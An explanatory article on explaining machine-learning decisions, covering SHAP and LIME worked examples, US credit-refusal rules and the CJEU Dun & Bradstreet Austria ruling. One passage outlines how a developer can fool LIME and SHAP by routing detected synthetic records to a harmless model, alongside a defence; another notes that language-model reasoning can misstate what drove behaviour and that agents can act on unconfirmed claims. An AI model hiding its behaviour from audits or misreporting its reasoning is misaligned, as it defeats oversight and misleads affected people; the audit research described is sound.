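# Explaining machine-learning decisions to non-engineers and auditors: from credit scores to language-model traces

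## What an explanation of a model's decision is, and who needs one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain to people, in terms they can understand, how machine-learning systems reach their outputs. A machine-learning model is a computer program that turns input data into an output, such as a risk score, using a rule derived from past examples rather than written by a programmer. Lenders, employers, public offices and courts use such models. Most of the people who are affected by the results, act on them or approve them cannot read code, and reading it would often not help them much.

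The word "explanation" can mean the information a system provides about the cause of an output, or what a person understands after examining that information. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) call the first an explanation and the second an interpretation. A chart that satisfies the engineer who built a model may give a bank customer nothing to act on. Tomsett and colleagues therefore ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is interpretable.

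### One refused application

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. The bank's model used her income, debts and payment history to estimate a 12% chance that she would fail to repay, and the bank lends only when that estimate is below 10%. Several people have reason to ask why she was refused, and they want different things from the answer.

The applicant may want to know what to change before she applies again, or she may think the refusal was wrong and want the bank to reverse it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes "recourse", the ability to change a future decision, from "contestability", having enough information to demand that someone revoke a past one. An explanation that helps with recourse can be useless for contesting a decision. If the bank tells her it would have lent to her had her income been $5,000 higher, she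 knows what to aim for. But if it refused her because her income was mistyped, she can't tell that from the explanation unless the bank also tells her which figure it used.

The caseworker wants to know whether to trust the score for this applicant. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish customer-facing employees, who work with the system directly, from the senior staff who decide what follows from a given score, so the caseworker may have no say over the 10% line. Explanations written by engineers often miss what either group needs. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual hand-off, in which engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have been transparent, while decision-makers want to know whether the data sources are sound and how the prediction would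 change if someone took a feasible step.

An auditor asks whether the bank followed its own process and whether an outsider can check that. Even a clear account from the bank's staff is not enough to answer these questions. Azarang (2026) notes in *From Traceability to Justifiability* that auditing standards treat asking people as weak evidence, so an auditor also has to inspect records or perform the work again. Auditors treat undocumented work as if it had not been done.

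A court asks whether the refusal was lawful. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that an answer needs the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. Explanation tools seldom produce anything like this. He cites earlier work in which lawyers saw passages of text with highlights on the fragments that most influenced the model's output, and were unsure how to interpret them.

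Tomsett and colleagues add the people who build the model, who want explanations that help them improve it, and the past borrowers whose records trained it, who may want to know how their data was used. Different groups' interests can conflict. For example, an applicant wants to know how to get a better score, but the lender may fear that applicants who understand the scoring too well will game it.

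Lists of roles like this one are useful but crude. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), based on a coding of 58 papers, argues that they conflate what people know with what they need. A loan applicant may be a statistician, for example, and even one who isn't may know things about her finances that no expert at the bank does.

### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

A feature is one item of input data, such as income or the number of missed payments. An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each result. The usual examples are a short decision tree and a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. A black-box model is one that a person cannot follow from input to output, because it is secret, too complex, or both. Whether a person can follow a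 model also depends on their expertise. Górski counts logistic regression as interpretable for someone well versed in machine learning, which most loan applicants are not.

The output of a black-box model is usually explained with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. One common kind is SHAP, which divides the output among the features. Another is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the input that would have changed the decision.

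An explanation can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering how the model behaves in general. The two can seem to conflict even when both are true. In Górski's example, income carries half of the weight across all cases, but credit history decides one particular case. An applicant in that case who received only the global figure would try to improve their income rather than their credit history.

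A page of plain English cannot fully describe a black-box model whose features interact in many ways. Suppose a simple points table adds 30 points for a steady job and subtracts 20 for each missed payment. The table is the model, and "a missed payment lowers the score by 20 points" is true of every applicant. In a model with interactions, a missed payment might matter a lot for someone with a short credit history and hardly at all for someone with a long one, unless that person has recently opened three new cards. The sentence about 20 points is then false for many applicants, and each correction adds another exception. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, different applicant profiles. If the interactions follow no pattern, a complete description has to list every profile.

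Real models do contain patterns, so they fall somewhere between the points table and the endless list. But a modern neural network passes its inputs through many layers of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a single parameter may not represent anything as simple as "pays late". Even experts often cannot understand the result. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a guest article on the OECD's AI site, attributes this difficulty to the layering, the number of parameters and non-linear dependencies, in which the same change in an input does not always shift the output by the same amount.

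Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that an explanation simpler than the model it explains must differ from the model on at least one input. He treats an explanation as a function g that stands in for the model f, and measures a function's complexity, K, by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs. If K(g) is smaller than K(f), the two functions can't agree on every input, because the shortest program for g would then also compute f, and it would be shorter than the shortest program for f.

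The theorem does not identify where the disagreements fall, and they might concern applicants who will never exist. No one can calculate K(f) in general, so the theorem cannot be used to determine whether a given large model has a compact equivalent that nobody has found. Rao also shows that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and remain accurate in its own region. So there may well be a short, true explanation of why the bank refused this woman, even if there is none for the bank's model as a whole.

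### Convincing and faithful explanations

The reason she receives may not be the true one. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output, while plausibility is how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often conflate the two. They point out that this is especially easy when the explanation comes from a second program trained on explanations that people wrote.

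Say a bank uses that design. The scoring model marks the woman down mainly because of her postcode. The letter-writing program, trained on years of loan officers' letters, writes that her income is low for the size of the loan. This is true, and an officer might have refused her for that reason. The explanation is clear, polite and believable, but it isn't why the model gave 12%. She spends a year increasing her income, and nobody questions the model's use of her postcode.

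An explanation can help people work better and still be wrong about how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show which ones the model used. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon do better with the tool because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used.

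"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" concludes that people's judgements of an explanation measure only its plausibility, because anyone who could tell whether it was faithful to the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself, for example by deleting the words the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Because any simplification loses something, the paper also recommends that researchers grade faithfulness by degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given use. In one of its examples, a judge relies on a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation to be the model's real reasoning. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

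### Explaining, tracing, reproducing and justifying

People who ask for "an explanation" may be asking for any of four things:

- Explaining an output means identifying what in the input and the model produced it.
- Tracing means establishing from records what happened, in what order, and with which version of the system.
- Reproducing means running the system again on the same input and getting the same output.
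- Justifying a decision means giving reasons why it was the right one to take, under the law and the bank's own rules.

The bank can succeed at one of these and fail at the rest. Its records may show that a certain version of the model received the application at 10:14 and returned 12%, and that an employee confirmed the refusal at 10:20. These records are a trace, and they don't include the reason for the 12% figure. An auditor who reruns the model and gets 12% again has good evidence that the records are accurate, but not that the model is fair, because an unfair model would also give the same result twice.

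*Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends tracing beyond a single decision to how and why a system was built, so that the records connect to the aims of those who govern it. But records can exist without supporting the decision based on them. Azarang describes a software pipeline that approved the release of an AI system based on fourteen evidence records. The field that should have identified the system under test was empty in all fourteen, so the evidence could have described a different system from the one released. He distinguishes tracing, which shows how things relate, from checking whether the evidence available at the time justified the step, and only the second can show that a step should not have been taken on that evidence.

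Writers disagree about whether justifying a decision requires explaining it. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats the explanation as one part of the justification. If a bank's model relied on a woman's postcode to refuse her credit, the bank could still justify the refusal by her low income on the first view, but not on the second.

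Górski leans towards the looser view, at least for what consumers should receive. People expect a judge to give legally sound reasons, not to report which neurons fired or how her mind wandered. He adds that a court which consults an expert may not simply announce that the expert has decided, and that a bank likewise should not justify a decision just by citing a score. The comparison is persuasive, but it is weaker when the hidden reason for a decision is what makes it wrongful. Górski himself notes that technical explanations can reveal that a model discriminates by age, which a person could then raise in court. An applicant given only a well-argued justification would not learn of the discrimination and so could not challenge it.

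Huang and Grote use "justification" more widely, to cover whether it is defensible to use the model on anyone at all. They point out that developers and the institutions that use a model have to show that it is reliable, while someone who contests a single decision has to find the error herself, usually with far less information.

### Language models and agents

The four tasks change when the system is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text. An LLM generates its output one piece at a time, and many LLMs write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the answer. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cautions that this reasoning is self-reported and can diverge from what actually drove the behaviour, even though it looks like an explanation.

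Reproducing an output is harder too. An LLM normally picks each piece of text partly at random, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how answers from commercial services vary even with the randomness turned off. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the lab attributes this mainly to the varying load on the provider's servers. Servers process requests in batches whose size changes with the load, and batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. Engineers can remove the variation, but doing so slows the model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. If a provider hasn't removed the variation, an auditor who reruns a request and gets a different answer learns little about whether the record is genuine.

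An agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs such as a browser or a database. A bank's agent might fetch the applicant's payslips, query a credit register and draft the refusal. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that the explanation then has to cover the whole sequence, for example why the agent chose one tool over another or carried a wrong figure forward from an early step.

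Such an account is built from the execution trace, the time-ordered record of one run. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) note that traces are often too long and complex for non-technical readers to inspect, and propose a method that turns a trace into a plain-language report. The method can flag a step where the agent acted as if it had confirmed something, such as the applicant's employment, when nothing in the trace supports it. It does not assess whether the agent's final answer was correct.

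## A refused loan in the United States: turning a score into stated reasons

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, has required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the Act's 1976 amendments, which gives examples of what a refused applicant would benefit from knowing, such as that she had lived in the area only a short time, had recently changed jobs, or already had too much debt. Each of these is a single fact about the applicant, so a lender that scores such facts one at a time can easily give them as reasons, but this is harder for a lender whose model combines hundreds of features.

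### What a refused applicant must receive

The detailed rules are in Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, issues the regulation and an official commentary on it.

CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. If the lender refuses, it must send her either the specific reasons or a notice that she can ask for them, in writing. If it sends only the notice, she has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous calendar year may do all of this orally.

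The lender must give specific reasons and include the main ones. Citing its internal policies or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. So the bank that refused the woman in the earlier example can't simply tell her that her estimated risk was 12% and its limit is 10%.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of her car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that her residence was too short. There is no fixed number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help.

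The reasons must also come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses her, the letter must give factors the officer reviewed. If her score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal, and the officer refuses her after a further assessment, the reasons must come from both stages.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when the lender relied on a credit report. According to the Federal Reserve's summary, the lender must disclose the credit score it used, the range of possible scores and the key factors that lowered the score. The lender usually lists at most four factors, or five if one is the number of inquiries (requests to see the applicant's credit report). These factors explain the credit score, but the lender may have refused the applicant for other reasons, so under the commentary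 they cannot replace the reasons that ECOA requires. An applicant may therefore get two lists in one letter and not realise that they explain different things.

### Reading reasons off a scorecard

A reason code is a short standard statement of a main reason for a credit decision, such as "too many recent inquiries". A lender that uses a points scorecard can attach a code to each factor. Most applicants score below the maximum on nearly every factor, so the lender then needs a rule for choosing which codes to put in the refusal letter.

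Under the commentary, the lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. It can also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either of these.

In the invented scorecard below, the pass mark is 180 and the applicant scored 140.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of just-passing applicants | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
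|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 50 | 20 | 65 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 40 | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| Recent inquiries | 20 | 32 | 12 | 35 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 35 | 30 | none | 32 | none |
| Debt relative to income | 40 | 31 | none | 38 | none |
| Total | 140 | 183 | | 215 | |

Her biggest problem is the length of her credit history when she is compared with people who just passed, and her missed payments when she is compared with everyone who applied. Both comparisons produce the same three reasons in a different order, and Regulation B does not require any particular order.

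Because the scorecard is the model, subtraction gives each factor's exact contribution to the gap. An examiner who has the scorecard and the averages can check the letter by hand.

The applicant can find out much less. She can compare "recent inquiries" with her credit report and may find an inquiry she never authorised. But the letter doesn't have to include the points or the averages, so she can't check the subtraction or tell how far she was from passing. If she matched the just-passing group on inquiries, she would gain 12 points and still be 28 short. To learn what would have been enough, she would need a counterfactual explanation.

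### Dividing a prediction among features that interact

A complex model has no column of points to read from. Suppose another lender uses a model with only two features, whether the applicant has missed a payment and whether her credit history is short. The model estimates these risks of default:

- 10% for an applicant with neither problem
- 30% for an applicant with a missed payment only
- 20% for an applicant with a short history only
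- 70% for an applicant with both

The woman this lender refuses has a missed payment and a short credit history. A missed payment adds 20 percentage points for someone with a long history and 50 for someone with a short one.

SHAP deals with this by averaging. It uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, give the formula for the share of feature i, which in slightly simplified notation is:

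φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain feature i. f(S) is the model's output when only the features in S take the applicant's values, and f(S ∪ {i}) is the output when feature i also takes the applicant's value. The fraction with the factorials is the weight given to each subset. This is equivalent to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output from adding feature i.

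Two features can be added in only two orders. An applicant with neither problem has a risk of 10%. If the missed payment comes first, it raises the risk to 30%, and the short history then raises it to 70%, so the missed payment gets 20 points and the short history 40. If the short history comes first, it adds 10 points and the missed payment then adds 50. Averaging the two orders gives the missed payment 35 points and the short history 25, which together make up the 60-point rise from 10% to 70%.

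If the comparison starts instead from an applicant who has also missed a payment but has a long credit history, the starting risk is 30%. Both women have missed a payment, so that feature gets 0 points in either order, and the short history gets all 40 points between 30% and 70%. The main reason has changed from the missed payment to the short history, although the model, the refused woman and the formula are the same.

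Both results are correct. The first explains why she is riskier than someone with a clean record, and the second explains why she is riskier than another person who missed a payment. On a scorecard, the points she lost for a short history would depend only on the length of the other person's history. Here she loses 25 or 40, depending on whether that person has also missed a payment.

For real models, exact values can take a long time to calculate because the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. Dwiyanti and colleagues note that TreeExplainer calculates them quickly for models built from decision trees. The software also has to give the model some value for each feature that is not in S. One common version takes these values from reference data and ignores how features normally go together, so it can test the model on people with almost impossible combinations of features.

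### Which reference group the rules accept

The official commentary uses averages over two groups of people, measured in scorecard points, rather than either of the single applicants used above. It also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results, so a lender could argue for using Shapley values with the same groups. The lender would calculate the split against each person in the group and average the results.

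Suppose the lender accepts applicants with an estimated risk of 30% or less. Of every 100 applicants, 10 have only a missed payment, 15 have only a short history, 5 have both and 70 have neither. The explanation of why the woman was refused depends on the group as follows.

| Reference group | Missed payment | Short history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 32 points | 21.5 points | Missed payment |
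| Applicants exactly at the 30% limit | 0 points | 40 points | Short history |
| Accepted applicants at 20% or 30% | 30 points | 16 points | Missed payment |

Using the two groups in the commentary can therefore give different main reasons. The reasons also depend on how the lender reads "slightly above" the passing score. If the lender counts only people exactly at the limit, everyone in the group has missed a payment, so the letter leaves out the missed payment. Yet without the missed payment, the woman's estimated risk would have been 20%, and the lender would have accepted her.

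A letter that left it out would be hard to reconcile with the commentary's ban on omitting a principal reason. But the commentary's method for choosing reasons assumes that each factor has its own score and includes no rule for factors that interact. A careful lender could run both comparisons and disclose every factor that ranks high in either.

### How LIME produces an explanation

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is another widely used post-hoc method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. It approximates a complex model near one applicant with a much simpler model, and works in five steps:

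1. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, for example with the missed payment removed or the credit history lengthened.
2. It runs the black-box model on every copy and records the outputs.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is higher the more closely the copy resembles the real applicant.
4. It fits a simple model to these outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, so that errors on close copies matter more than errors on distant ones.
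5. It reports the simple model's weights as the explanation.

LIME only requires running the black-box model, so an outsider can use it without seeing the code. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes LIME and SHAP as variants of the same idea. Both change parts of the input (words, in the case of text) and track how the output changes.

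The two-feature example has only four possible profiles. Suppose the refused woman's profile gets a weight of 1, profiles that differ from hers in one feature get 0.5, and the profile that differs in both gets 0.1. The best-fitting sum starts at −10% and adds 44 percentage points for the missed payment and 34 for the short history. It puts her risk at 68%, close to the model's 70%, but gives an applicant with neither problem an impossible risk of −10%. The sum can still explain her case, because LIME aims to be accurate only near her profile, but using it for other applicants would give badly wrong results.

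The person running LIME also chooses how quickly the weights fall with distance. If all four profiles count equally, the missed payment gets 35 points and the short history 25. These happen to be the Shapley values measured from the applicant with neither problem.

### Disagreement and manipulation

The three calculations explain the same refusal differently. One gives the missed payment 35 points and the short history 25, another gives them 0 and 40, and the third gives them 44 and 34. All three are arithmetically correct, and a reader could not tell from a letter that named only the factors which calculation the lender had used.

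For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed data scientists and compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of data. The methods often differed in which features they ranked as most important and in what order. The data scientists had no principled way to settle these differences, and often chose the method they knew or liked best.

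Later evidence suggests that practitioners still have trouble judging explanations. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people from industry and universities who worked on explaining language software. They found that 73% had low satisfaction with existing methods, and they list evaluating the quality of an explanation as one of the main difficulties. The sample is small and the study didn't specifically concern credit scoring, so it is better evidence that practitioners share this complaint than of how often explanations fail.

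When different methods or reference groups produce different reasons for a refusal, a lender might pick the one that keeps an awkward factor out of its letters. An auditor would discover this only by trying the others.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how a dishonest developer can go further and hide discrimination from both methods. Many of the artificial records that the methods create look unlike any real applicant, such as a 19-year-old with a 25-year credit history. The developer adds a component that recognises these records and sends them to a harmless model, while real applications go to one that discriminates, for example by sex. The resulting explanation mostly describes the harmless model, which bases its decisions on something else.

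*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a defence that looks for altered records the system treats differently from similar real ones. An auditor with access to the code could also look for the hidden switch directly. But an auditor who can only send test applications to a supplier's system should not treat a clean SHAP chart as proof that the system does not discriminate.

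### What readers make of a SHAP chart

SHAP software usually displays its results as a bar chart or a "waterfall" chart, which starts from the average prediction and shows how each feature raises or lowers it. Dwiyanti and colleagues tested whether text generated by ChatGPT makes these charts easier to understand.

Their example was a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex, trained on the records of 608 people. Five lay readers and two doctors rated how understandable three versions of the explanation were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The lay readers gave the chart alone an average of 1.55. Adding generic text raised this to 2.64, and text that also used descriptions of the features and the model's purpose raised it to 3.28. The doctors' averages were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2. The doctors could already interpret the charts and preferred short explanations to elaborate ones.

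Dwiyanti and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and seven people are too few to support general conclusions. The participants also rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they were right about the model. Lay readers' confidence that they understood its reasoning rose from 1.6 with the chart alone to 3.8 with the fullest text. That increase would be welcome only if the text were accurate, since confidence in a wrong explanation is harmful.

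ChatGPT sometimes confused the average prediction across all patients with the prediction for the patient in question, so the developers added instructions defining the symbols. Even with these, the sample text for one patient attributes a high enzyme level to possible liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". This is plausible medical background, but the predictive model had no data on alcohol, and a reader could easily mistake alcohol use for a factor in the prediction.

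This kind of addition could also be a legal problem in a credit letter. If SHAP identified a high card balance and the generated text added that the applicant probably spends too much, the letter would include a reason the lender never scored.

### The withdrawn circulars and the rules that remain

The CFPB issued two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately.

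Many lenders' letters use standard reasons like those on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms. In Circular 2023-03, later published in the Federal Register, the CFPB (2024) explained that a lender may not tick the closest reason if it does not accurately describe the factor that counted in the decision. The lender must change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason.

It gave two examples. If an algorithm refused someone a loan because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender treated her profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought.

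The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents*, an article by the law firm Venable, lists them among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day. The CFPB said that the withdrawal was not necessarily final and that it would continue to review whether to retain the documents.

Lenders' legal duties stayed the same after the withdrawal, because the circulars were statements of policy and imposed no legal requirements of their own. The Act still requires a statement of reasons, Regulation B still requires the reasons to be specific, and the official commentary still requires them to describe the factors the lender actually used. None of these contains an exception for complex models. The commentary on the sample forms also rules out ticking the closest available reason when it is not the real one. Lenders did lose the CFPB's own view of how these rules apply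 to cases like the profession and the shops. Venable advises companies not to treat withdrawn guidance as irrelevant, since other regulators and courts may have adopted the same reading.

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B through an April 2026 rule. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the notice of reasons among the rule's core changes. The most important change for a refused applicant affects what she can do with the reasons. Regulation B previously recognised that a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group. Under the new rule, such a practice breaches the Act only if the lender uses it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

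The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and does not affect state anti-discrimination laws or the federal Fair Housing Act, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. An applicant who learns that her postcode counted against her may still have a claim under those laws. Under ECOA, a letter that names her postcode gives her a fact to start from but does not show what the lender intended.

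National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* reports that a May 2026 rule removed the reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must submit on small-business loans. An individual applicant's right to reasons is a separate matter, but regulators will find it harder to detect patterns in refusals that no single applicant could notice.

### Whether such reasons are good enough

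Lenders have a reasonable case that they are. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons, and neither it nor the commentary requires a full account of the model. The commentary allows any method that gives results substantially similar to those of the two it describes, and it does not require lenders to explain how a factor counted. A short list of real factors can still help an applicant find a mistake in her credit report or see what to work on. Lenders can also point out that the choice of reference group changes the order of the reasons on an ordinary scorecard, so this issue is not new. According to Venable, many in the industry regarded the CFPB's guidance as too prescriptive.

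There is some evidence that the tools can do this job. In a study published in 2022, FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools on credit models. They found that some tools could reliably identify features that mattered to a model's predictions about refused applicants, but quality varied and no tool was best at everything. These findings support a lender that has tested its own tool on its own model much more than one that installs a popular package and copies the top four features into its letters.

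The lenders' argument is weakest where features interact strongly. On the scorecard above, both reference groups produced the same three reasons. In the two-feature model, one reading of the rules removed a reason without which the lender would have approved the loan. Lenders could measure how often the choice of group changes the reasons by calculating them against both of the commentary's groups for a sample of refused applicants. If the two lists nearly always contain the same factors, the choice hardly matters for that model. If they often differ, the lender should justify its choice before describing either list as *the* reasons. An examiner could ask for the results, along with the reference data and settings used to produce the letters.

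The applicant can't run such a test, and she can't tell from a letter that lists only "income" whether the lender used a mistyped figure. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a refused customer all the data that the AI used, and give her a way to correct it.

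## A refused phone contract in Austria: what the person affected must be told

In the European Union, the duty to explain an automated refusal comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include cases where a contract requires such a decision or the person has explicitly consented. In these two cases, the organisation must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

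Lawyers argued for years over whether these provisions create a right to an explanation. According to *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025), the dispute arose because the GDPR mentions such a right only in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law. The EU's highest court settled the question in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month.

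### The refusal and the first explanation

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with an Austrian customer, called CK in the court papers. It relied on an automated assessment from the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) describes what happened next in its judgment *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

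CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had already sent her a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally towards it. In October 2019 the court ruled that this was too little for her to understand how the company had arrived at her score, and that the company should at least have given adequate reasons for withholding the rest.

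The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet sent nothing further. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, and the city refused because it thought the company had already done enough. She then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out what exactly the company owed her. It appointed an expert, who listed a minimum:

- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
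- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether her information was accurate.

There was good reason to check the explanation, because the score that Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment that led to the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information did not match the facts. If so, CK had received an easily readable explanation of a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

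### What the Court required

The Vienna court asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR. On 27 February 2025 the CJEU answered that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and she must be able to understand which of her personal data it used. It cannot refuse because the calculation is too complex.

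The Court reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest a decision and give their view of it, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons for it. A company therefore does not meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail. Neither is concise and intelligible enough. A customer given a formula with hundreds of weights probably still can't tell why the operator refused her. The ruling seems to allow a company to explain a decision by disclosing a simple rule, such as a short points table with a sentence on how to read it.

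The Court suggested that the Vienna court could also accept an explanation in which the company tells the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm, but must explain*, a Swiss legal commentary, calls this a good method and links it to academic work on counterfactual explanations.

If the Vienna court finds that the score Dun & Bradstreet disclosed differed from the assessment behind the refusal, the company must also explain why. A separate part of Article 15 gives people access to their data so they can check it for errors. A European applicant whose income was mistyped can therefore ask to see the figure, while an American applicant may receive a letter that lists only "income".

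The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, which makes the explanation easier to read but harder to verify. A specialist with the formula, CK's values and the intervals could recalculate her score. CK cannot do this from a plain-language account, so someone with more access has to check the explanation for her.

### The procedure for trade secrets

The ruling on trade secrets makes such a check possible. An Austrian statute generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion, because an authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

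A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must now give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The person may receive only part of the material, but protecting secrets cannot justify withholding all information.

A judge could therefore compare CK's score with those of other customers without showing her theirs, or have an expert test whether the company's plain-language account matches its formula. How well this works will depend on whether authorities and courts have people who can do such tests.

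### What the Austrian authorities and courts did next

The case then went back to the Vienna court, because the CJEU interprets the law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. The Vienna court does not appear to have published a ruling in CK's case since. Other Austrian decisions show how the judgment works in practice.

On 11 March 2025 the data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the trade association for financial service providers. In it, the authority said that a general description of how scoring works will probably not be enough and that the explanation must deal with the individual person's case. Companies that invoke trade secrets may have to give the authority the material, and the authority can fine those that break the duty to inform. In September, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*,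 the authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring one complainant for automated decisions without that person's consent.

The courts have been stricter about who can claim an explanation. In 2023 the CJEU held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be an automated decision if another company's action depends heavily on it. On 11 June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), applied this to the case of a consumer whose score had been requested from a credit agency by a mail-order company in 2019. The data protection authority had ordered the agency to explain the score, and a lower court had upheld the order because such scores generally played a decisive part in what the agency's clients did next. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that ruling because the mere possibility of an automated decision was not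 enough. The lower court should have established that there was a particular decision about this consumer, that the score decisively influenced it, and that it had legal or similarly significant effects on him.

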